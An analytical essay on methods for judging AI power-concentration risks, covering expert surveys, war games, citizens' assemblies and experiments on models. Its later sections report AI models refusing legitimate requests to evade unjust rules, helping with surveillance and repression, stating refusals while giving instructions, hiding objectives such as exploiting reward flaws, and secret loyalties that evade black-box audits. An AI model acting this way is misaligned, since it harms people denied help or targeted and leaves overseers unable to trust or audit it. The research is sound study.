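Asking more people can at least show whether one forecaster's worries are unusual. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The organisers usually want the experts to reach agreement, but in a Policy Delphi, a variant for questions with no single correct answer, they look for the range of opinion and the reasons behind it.

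*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of experts on European AI governance. The organisers invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part, about one in seven. Twenty-two answered the first round: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five from the European Commission and Parliament, and two from industry. Nineteen answered the second round, twelve of whom had also answered the first. The organisers passed on only general findings between rounds and let new people join, so the results cannot show whether experts change their minds when they hear one another's arguments.

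Participants in the first round could choose up to three risks to democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 (55%) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten (46%) chose disinformation and related electoral manipulation, and nine (41%) chose bias and discrimination. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. The top two risks were two votes apart. The participants weren't a random sample of European experts, but even if they had been, the 55% would have had a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

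The list of risks did not include a government that uses AI to seize power. The closest option was "privacy and surveillance", which five people chose. So the panel does not contradict nonplus, who thinks heads of government are the larger danger, because nobody asked the panel to compare the two.

On policy, the panel agreed most about enforcement. More than four in five thought it important to give the EU's AI Office and national authorities enough resources, and four in five rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Several respondents worked for EU institutions, and only one person from industry answered the second round. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this make-up may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

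The participants split on whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI instead of mainly regulating its uses. Some 58% agreed, just short of the 60% the organisers required for even a low level of consensus, while 21% disagreed and the rest were neutral. They also disagreed on whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced models. In written comments, one participant wanted a European public AI laboratory with €100 billion in funding over ten years. Another wanted Europe to stop treating AI as a race and first ask what its societies need.

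The most useful result for judging proposals is the gap between what participants wanted and what they expected. About 86% thought strong global institutions for AI by 2030 would be desirable, but only about 28% thought them likely. The same gap appeared for citizens' panels. Several participants praised citizen participation in their comments, but as a group they ranked it last among their priorities, perhaps because they doubted it would happen. Campaigning for a policy that looks excellent in theory can be a poor use of time if legislators are very unlikely to adopt it. But experts who expect a policy to fail may stop arguing for it, which makes failure more likely.

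The panel answered questions in 2024 about rules for that year's AI. Ojanen and colleagues note that governments have not since imposed severe restrictions on large models on safety grounds, as the panel expected. This confirms one prediction about adoption, but it doesn't show what such restrictions would have achieved.

### Crisis exercises

In a crisis exercise, unlike a questionnaire, experts have to respond to other people's decisions. Armies have used such games to train officers since Prussia developed them in the late eighteenth century, and businesses, hospitals and governments have since adopted them. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), researchers studying the future of AI had not yet used them.

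Intelligence Rising was one of the first games to fill the gap. Players play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft or Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An outside specialist questioned them about what they remembered and thought.

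Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which weakens the case for strategies that depend on one side having a long lead. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. When one bloc was about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI, and players did this without being told about deterrence by sabotage. Disrupting chip supplies slowed progress and made relations less stable, but did not stop the race.

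Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, which usually happened only after a government forced its companies to comply, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Even then, players struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. The facilitators came to think that a deal between the blocs had to guarantee that each side could keep its own form of government. They also grew more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if such a deal was in place. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, is meant to stay ahead until its rivals accept its terms.

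Exercises are good at revealing moves that nobody had planned for. An analyst writing a strategy alone tends to give the opponent only the replies that the strategy can handle, whereas a bored or competitive human opponent will try something else. Exercises can also show where nobody has clear authority to act. RAND, an American research institute, developed its "Day After" exercises for nuclear crises in the 1990s and has adapted them for advanced AI. Players act as senior officials advising the president in a future crisis, then return to the present and decide what the government should have prepared. Suppose they agree within ten minutes that a rogue model must be shut down, then spend an hour arguing about who can order a private company, or a data centre in another country, to do it. They have found a possible gap in the law, which a lawyer can then check. A real gap would be worth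 fixing even if the scenario were very unlikely.

How often an event occurs in the games is weak evidence of how likely it is in reality. Blocs went to war in many of the games, but the designers chose a scenario with a race in it, and one of their two stated purposes was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. If the rules let all teams do research at a similar speed, the teams will tend to finish together. The 43 games had much the same rules and facilitators, so they are more like one experiment repeated than 43 independent forecasts. The players also differ from the people they represent. They don't risk prison or losing an election over what they do in a game. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which is some reason to doubt their portrayal of the Chinese leadership.

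For the same reason, exercises have not measured the effects of policies. In principle, organisers could partly do so by running many copies of one game, giving a randomly chosen half of them a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and comparing how many games in each group end in war. They would need about 90 games in each group to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share ending in war, by the usual statistical standards. At the rate of Intelligence Rising, that would take roughly 16 years. Shorter games would speed this up, but the result would still show only how a hotline affects people who know they are playing a game.

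### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Forecasters can address a policy's effect more directly by estimating the chance of a seizure of power by 2040 if Congress passes a testing law by 2028, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates is not necessarily the effect of the law.

Public figures often supply only half of such a pair. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in a personal capacity. In the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Rob Wiblin reports Christiano's view that the risk of an AI takeover is perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. Christiano thinks the risk would still be "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. He evidently expects the precautions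 to help. But someone who thinks they would cut the risk to 40% could say the same thing as someone who thinks they would cut it to 15%, and the two should support very different policies.

Comparing forecasts of harm with and without a law doesn't settle whether the law helps, because governments tend to act where trouble has already appeared. A forecaster who assumes the law passes is therefore assuming, on average, a more dangerous world.

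An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. Without the law the chance of a seizure of power is 20% in a dangerous world and 2% in a calm one, and the law halves the risk in both. Congress passes it with probability 80% if the world is dangerous and 10% if it is calm. Then

risk if passed = (0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 9.0%

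risk if not passed = (0.2 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%) / (0.2 + 0.9) = 5.3%

A perfectly accurate forecaster would give these two answers, and a careless reader would conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk, when the law halves it. The opposite error is also possible: if well-run governments are the most likely to adopt the law, it can look more effective than it is.

Researchers can reduce the problem by wording the questions differently. They might ask what the risk would be if a coin toss had decided whether the law passed, so that its passage didn't depend on how dangerous the world was. They might also ask separately about dangerous and calm worlds. In the example, the answers would then be 10% with the law and 20% without it in the dangerous world, and 1% and 2% in the calm one. The first method works only if forecasters can keep the imagined coin toss in mind, and the second only if researchers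 have divided up the worlds in the right way. Coin-toss forecasts are also harder to check, because Congress won't decide by coin toss. Even with the ordinary questions, at most one of the two forecasts can be checked, because Congress will either pass the law or not.

That leaves the forecasters' past record as the main reason to trust them. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in large forecasting tournaments. One of them, the professional forecaster deneufville, writes that superforecasters consistently beat both a control group and intelligence analysts in a tournament run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. This is good evidence that forecasting skill exists, but a good record on ordinary political and economic questions doesn't necessarily carry over to AI.

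Their record on AI is weaker. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it about a 2% chance and the specialists about 9%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. One surprise doesn't prove that a group is badly calibrated, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but it is a reason to suspect that people who give low figures for AI dangers have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Correcting for this wouldn't necessarily raise their estimate of the likelihood of power concentration by much, because faster progress might also alarm legislators sooner.

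Forecasts of intermediate outcomes are much easier to score than forecasts of rare events, because a few years without a rare event will not show which forecaster is right. If a state passes an incident-reporting law this year, forecasters can predict what share of reports will arrive on time next year, or whether the evaluators will receive the full model. A forecaster can answer fifty such questions and learn within two years how accurate the answers were. Legislators could then give more weight to forecasters who had predicted compliance well, though that record would not prove that they can also predict coups.

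## Experiments in public deliberation

Forecasters and players in crisis exercises are mostly specialists, but researchers have also asked ordinary people how AI should behave and, in one case, trained a model on the answers. Public deliberation is therefore one of the few forms of democratic control with any results from working AI systems. But AI companies ran or paid for most of the trials and chose the questions.

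### From a sample to a decision

In a typical experiment, organisers recruit a sample of people, preferably by lot, so that it resembles the population. They write statements or invite them from participants, who then vote on the statements or discuss them in small groups. The organisers combine the votes into one result, and whoever controls the AI system decides what to do with it.

A random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the population's view on a yes-or-no question. But this holds only if the people who accept the invitation think like those who decline it.

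Many trials borrow their method from Taiwan, where a civic project called vTaiwan took up the dispute between Uber and the taxi trade in 2015. It used Polis, an online tool where people can post statements and agree with, disagree with or skip other people's. They can't reply to one another, so they have little to gain by abusing an opponent. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that opposing groups both accept. Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, a Korean article on the project, reports that about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes in a month. About 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to improve the taxi industry. Three ministries then discussed the points of agreement at a broadcast meeting, and the transport ministry promised to revise its rules. The conflict continued, however. In 2016 a new law raised the fines on Uber drivers, and Uber left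 Taiwan for a time.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write a "constitution", the list of principles used in Anthropic's training method, for an AI model. In this method, an AI model judges possible answers against the principles, and training then favours the answers it judged better.

The organisers recruited 1,094 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 35 each. Their votes divided them into two groups, and the researchers preferred statements that both groups supported. In simplified form, the scoring rule multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If the groups have 700 and 300 members, a statement with 80% support in the larger and 30% in the smaller has 65% support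 overall and scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it. The rule protects the smaller group but drops the questions on which people disagree most, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty.

About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the public constitution changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the public's values reduced the bias. The researchers had removed, merged and reworded statements before training, so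 some of the difference might come from the wording.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 to the public in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, though it was free to adopt none. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's new constitution of January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts but not from the public. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic have also grown closer. By 2025 Saffron Huang, who co-founded the nonprofit, was a researcher at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*.

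In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. The survey was far larger than the 2023 experiment, but it gave participants no say over any rule.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

OpenAI also began its experiments in 2023, when it gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build ways of collecting public input. The company seems to have considered giving the public a larger role. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked Audrey Tang, then the minister, how far AI policy could be decided by public deliberation. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

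OpenAI's most direct use of public input came in August 2025. The company asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to questions involving disputed values. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, and reported that people largely agreed with the rules. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

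So public input changed the rules for deployed models, which the grants had not done. But a changed rule affects users only if training makes the model follow it. Showing that would require a comparison like Anthropic's, between two models that differ only in the rule.

Agreement between the public and a company is also a poor measure of the public's influence. Suppose participants make 100 recommendations, the company already follows 75 of them, and it adopts five more. It can truthfully say that it follows 80% of the recommendations. But only 25 of them would have required a change, and it adopted a fifth of those. Even that fraction could overstate the public's influence, because the company might have made some of the five changes anyway.

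### The Habermas Machine

In trials with 5,734 people in Britain, Google DeepMind tested whether AI can help a group find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024. They named their system the "Habermas Machine", after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The members read the leading statements, wrote criticisms, and got a revised version.

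Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled facilitator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The machine's drafts also gave weight to minority criticisms.

The participants mostly discussed British public policy. The experiment measured whether they liked a text and whether their views moved closer together, but they had no power over the AI system, Google or the government. Agreement can also be a doubtful aim, because a machine that learns to write statements everyone will accept may learn to write vague ones, although the researchers also had raters judge quality and clarity.

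Organisers have continued to test AI as a moderator. At a forum in Taiwan in November 2026, AI agents led a group of citizens through a discussion of phones in schools, according to the Taiwanese news report *韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性* (聯合新聞網). One agent had a voice modelled on Tang's.

An AI moderator that summarises what the world wants may skew the summary towards its own values. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey.

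### Voting in circles

Even a perfect sample of well-informed people may not have a single collective opinion. Suppose three voters rank three policies for frontier AI.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Stop | Slow down | Full speed |
| Ben | Slow down | Full speed | Stop |
| Carla | Full speed | Stop | Slow down |

Carla thinks a slowdown would sacrifice the benefits of AI without removing the danger. Ana and Carla prefer stopping to slowing down, Ana and Ben prefer slowing down to full speed, and Ben and Carla prefer full speed to stopping. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle.

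Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the outcome, even though all three possible orders look fair. If the group first votes between stopping and slowing down, stopping wins but then loses to full speed. If it first votes between slowing down and full speed, slowing down wins but then loses to stopping. If it first votes between full speed and stopping, full speed wins but then loses to slowing down.

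Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. If a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows the voters whenever they all agree, and ranks any two options only by how voters rank those two, it must make one voter a dictator.

Discussion can make cycles less likely. If all three voters saw slowing down as a compromise between the extremes, none of them would rank it last, and the cycle would disappear. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found in a study of deliberative polls that discussion tended to move people towards a shared ordering of this kind, especially on less familiar issues.

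Polis avoids cycles because people judge each statement separately. But they can approve two principles that conflict, such as always telling the truth and never causing distress, and then the company or its model has to decide which takes priority. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which breaks most cycles by comparing the sizes of the majorities. Ana, Ben and Carla's votes would still produce a tie, because all three majorities are the same size.

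### Where the public could decide

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply this branch of mathematics, called social choice theory, to the whole process of building an AI system. They note that Anthropic's public constitution had no formal guarantees of fairness, and suggest treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners, for which theorists have worked out ways to represent minorities. They also identify decisions the public could make well before and after the principles are chosen.

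| Stage | What the public could decide | How to combine people's views |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Whether to allow it, and what the system must prove first | Elect a set of tests, then take the median of the pass marks people propose |
| Collecting data | Which kinds of data to use or exclude | Divide the data set according to people's preferred shares |
| Choosing a design | Limits on energy use, or a demand for explainable decisions | Let groups veto designs they find unacceptable |
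| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow | Elect a list of principles |
| Deployment | Whether the system has met the agreed tests | Hold an explicit vote |
| Use | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Agree general rules in advance, since nobody can vote on every answer |

Using the median makes it hard for one group to distort a pass mark. If five groups would accept error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, both the mean and the median are 3%. If the last group demands 50% instead, the mean rises to 12% while the median stays at 3%.

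Bachmann and colleagues also propose ways to test whether a finished system responds to public input. One is to run it with and without a group's stated preferences and count how often the group prefers the result produced without them. Another is to look for groups that repeatedly lose out. In their example, a chatbot that advises school leavers keeps omitting a university that offers suitable courses. These tests could catch a company that collects opinions and ignores them. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried them on a real system.

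Their mathematical model leaves the company out of the list of stakeholders because the company has the final say over how the system treats everyone's preferences. A company could pass every test, then, and still be able to end public input the next day. Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 study both concerned the values used in fine-tuning, after the companies had decided to build the models.

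### An assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents the whole of humanity to act as a trusted witness between rival companies and states. The assembly would also set the pace of frontier AI, which companies have so far decided themselves.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that randomly chosen citizens should have a role in governing AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

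Different kinds of AI could advance at different speeds. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let safe and useful kinds, such as translation, keep accelerating and move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. An assembly could debate which systems belong in each group, and this might be easier than choosing one speed for all AI.

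Landemore's other essay sets out a timetable with three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots, some of which reach around a billion people a month, to ask the public what AI should do and never do. This could produce a draft within months, which people would then revise in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could amend or replace the earlier drafts. She accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users do not represent humanity and the companies control the models that summarise their answers. That control is a severe problem when the question is how fast AI should develop, because the companies would be running a consultation about their own growth.

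The proposal also asks one body to do two different jobs. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* separates questions of value from technical diagnosis. An assembly is well placed to say how much risk a society should bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. It would struggle to work out why a model escaped its test environment, because that takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. So an assembly could set the pace and review whether companies had kept to it, but it would depend on technical inspectors for the facts. If Beijing didn't trust the inspectors, a fair assembly would not reassure it much. It would also be hard to recruit a sample in China that could speak freely.

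The assembly would also have no legal power. Landemore expects a global constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although no court can enforce it. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips. That threat is weakest against the United States, which leads the field and controls much of the chip supply. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, had also just rejected a slowdown. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), published in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans, reports that White House adviser David Sacks told companies they were free to slow down on their own, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering.

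### Whether governments follow the advice

Citizens' assemblies have a long record outside AI. In *AI governance*, DemocracyNext, which campaigns for assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021. The count shows only that governments are willing to hold them.

Ireland is the most commonly cited success. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman backed same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then considered abortion. About 64% of its voting members favoured allowing it without restriction as to reason, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

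The Irish record also includes failures. The convention narrowly recommended lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, and 73% of voters rejected this in 2015. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly, though the government had changed some of the wording. Governments choose which questions assemblies consider, and they may prefer those on which they already want to act. The Irish successes therefore don't show that an assembly can get an unwilling government to act.

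France held its Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019 and 2020. Its 150 members made 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

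Irish assemblies had the most effect when a referendum followed, because voters then made a binding decision that ministers could not quietly weaken. No such procedure exists for a company or for the world as a whole.

### Adjusting the product

The newsletter Obsolete makes the main objection to these trials, which is that AI companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. Since the companies decide whether and how to use the answers, Obsolete regards the public constitution as little more than "market research". It adds that in a February 2026 podcast Dario Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, then said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are too slow, though under his own forecast for very capable AI they have little time to catch up.

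The newsletter doubts that any public would choose to build a technology meant to replace its own labour. Polls suggest that Americans want more caution. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which argues for stronger rules, reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But someone who wants AI to advance more slowly may still want it built, and people can change their minds after hearing the arguments. An assembly could find out whether they do, if it were allowed to decide against building the technology.

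Landemore would reply that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate, and the lower bias of Anthropic's public model gives that some support. This is a good reason for a company to ask people about its product, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people have no say in whether the company builds it.

Another reply is to give public input some force. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. The council would select three AI constitutions from a pool submitted by companies, researchers and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Few companies would turn down the money, and private customers might come to expect the same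 standard. The council would have real power over how models behave, but it could not refuse all AI, a government agency would screen the constitutions first, and a company willing to forgo the contracts could ignore the council.

The fullest answer is to ask the public earlier. The scheme of Bachmann and colleagues puts authorisation first, and a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development would also let people reject the speed that companies prefer. Elected legislatures can already do this, with legal force that no assembly has. An assembly could advise a legislature that has promised to vote on each recommendation.

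The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring publics than to small groups that meet for a limited time, such as assemblies. Once an assembly disbands, it can't punish a company for breaking a promise, while a union, a political party or a campaign group can keep pressing the company for years.

Researchers could measure control more directly if a company let them. Suppose a company plans 20 new features and picks ten at random. It signs a contract that lets a citizens' panel block the release of any of those ten, while the panel only gives advice on the other ten. Researchers would record which features the panel opposed in each group and which of those the company released anyway. If the company dropped the opposed features only where the contract required it to, the panel's advice alone had little effect.

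## Experiments on AI systems

A trial like that needs a company's consent, but many experiments on AI models don't, because anyone with an account can send a model thousands of requests and tally its responses. Researchers have used such experiments to test parts of two premises of the dependence argument: that AI can do the work of the people a ruler relies on, and that it will obey orders those people would have refused. They have also tested one of the main remedies, auditing models for hidden loyalties.

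### Persuasion

Anyone who wants to win or keep power needs people to argue their case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do this as well as skilled humans. They released the study in June 2026 and have since revised it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the research.

Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

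| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

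AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more checkable claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

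In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Canvassers might do better face to face, and giving a few pence is very different from voting.

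The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

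Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in ten to have such a conversation. Average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points if people voted the same day, and by about 0.2 points if they voted ten months later. The larger shift could matter in a close contest, although points on an opinion scale aren't votes and the other side could use AI too. A campaign would find it hard to get a tenth of the electorate to chat about policy for 14 minutes without paying them. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

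Giving everyone access to the best AI would not fully solve this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest use the same few models, the companies that supply those models can favor one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people of extreme positions, such as support for terrorism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request to do so. Running an influence campaign takes more than persuading people in single conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that even a version without safeguards fell well short of being able to run an influence operation by itself. So the experiments show that AI can replace skilled persuaders in typed conversations,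 but not yet the people who organise campaigns.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Forethought's main remedy for hidden loyalties is an audit, which works only if auditors can find what someone has concealed. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth failed, and was the only one that could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data.

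This supports the demand that auditors get full access, though four teams are a very small sample. The objective was also unlike a political loyalty, since it was about exploiting flaws in the system that scored the model during training. The teams had good reason to think there was something to find, whereas most models that a real auditor examines may have nothing wrong with them, and the auditor has to decide when to stop looking.

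Later work is less encouraging. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a model's loyalty to a particular politician. Auditors who were not told whom the model served mostly missed it.

A clean audit is more reassuring when auditors catch a larger share of hidden loyalties. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden loyalty and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch three in four of these loyalties, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of having one. If they catch only one in five, the chance is 8.2%, close to the 10% chance before the audit.

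*AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to measure that success rate, using 56 models with planted behaviours. Its creators used these models to test an AI investigator with different sets of tools. Some tools that performed well alone did not help the investigator, and it did best with tools for questioning a model from outside. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, the team that could only question the model from outside failed. Perhaps human experts make better use of a model's internals than an AI investigator can so far. The investigator's success also varied greatly with how the developers had trained the model, so a good record on one kind of hidden behaviour may not carry over to another.

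A law that prescribed one auditing method would therefore be premature. A regulator could instead test would-be auditors on a mixture of clean and doctored models, and license those who reliably told the two apart.

### Requests for help with repression

Hardly any published studies test how models respond to unlawful orders in the strict sense, where the order comes through a chain of command and a law forbids the act. Researchers have mostly asked commercial models for help, as an ordinary user would.

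In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. The scenarios were based on what authoritarian rulers have done, and included requests to build a mass surveillance system and to search a company's user data for its critics. Other AI models graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Hall published all the prompts and answers, but had not yet checked the grading against human judgement or submitted the work for peer review.

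He also varied the difficulty over six levels. Euphemisms made the models somewhat more compliant. When he gave them routine programming work on systems with a plainly repressive purpose, all five complied almost every time. This is a serious weakness, because much of a repressive state's work consists of small technical tasks. Human officials have the same weakness when a ministry divides a job so that each sees only a harmless part, but the models could see the purpose in the files they were editing.

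Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, typed 55 plain requests for help with surveillance into the ChatGPT website between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33 of them. GPT-5.4 did much better on Hall's direct requests, probably in large part because the requests were different. Hall's had an authoritarian aim, while some of Hussain and Vincent's, such as a request for a facial recognition system that uses several cameras, could have come from an ordinary engineer. Hussain and Vincent chose their prompts to show what harmful help looks like, so 33 in 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance. ChatGPT also sometimes stated a refusal and then gave detailed instructions, so researchers who count only stated refusals will overestimate how often a model withholds help.

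In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more controlled test with 24 models, half American and half Chinese. They wrote 576 requests from users who wanted to gain power, weaken someone else, or take power from someone. The requests mention no method, so a refusal can't be a reaction to the method.

| What the user wants | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
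| To weaken someone else without gaining power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a society | 41.3% |

All 24 models refused to help with power grabs most often and with harmless gains least often, as people who want AI to act as a check on rulers would hope. But the models still gave some help in more than half the cases in which a whole society would lose power. They also refused 20.3% of comparison requests, which touched on other sensitive matters but shifted no power. The models that refused most in one category tended to refuse most in the others, so some of what looks like resistance to power grabs is general caution.

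Martorell and colleagues also varied who was asking. The odds that a model refused to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter if officials passed orders down through AI systems. Nationality mattered much less. Both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help the United States take power from others, but average refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points.

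None of these tests measures whether a model follows the law. One of Hall's scenarios is a court reform that ends judicial independence, which a parliament might pass legally. To test law-following AI, researchers would need pairs of orders that differ only in whether the law allows them. They would count the unlawful orders the model obeyed and the lawful ones it refused. A general would care at least as much about the refusals of lawful orders, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who decides which uses a model may refuse.

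### Refusals that help rulers

A high refusal rate can also serve the people in power. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. After a coup, such a model might refuse to help citizens evade the new government's orders.

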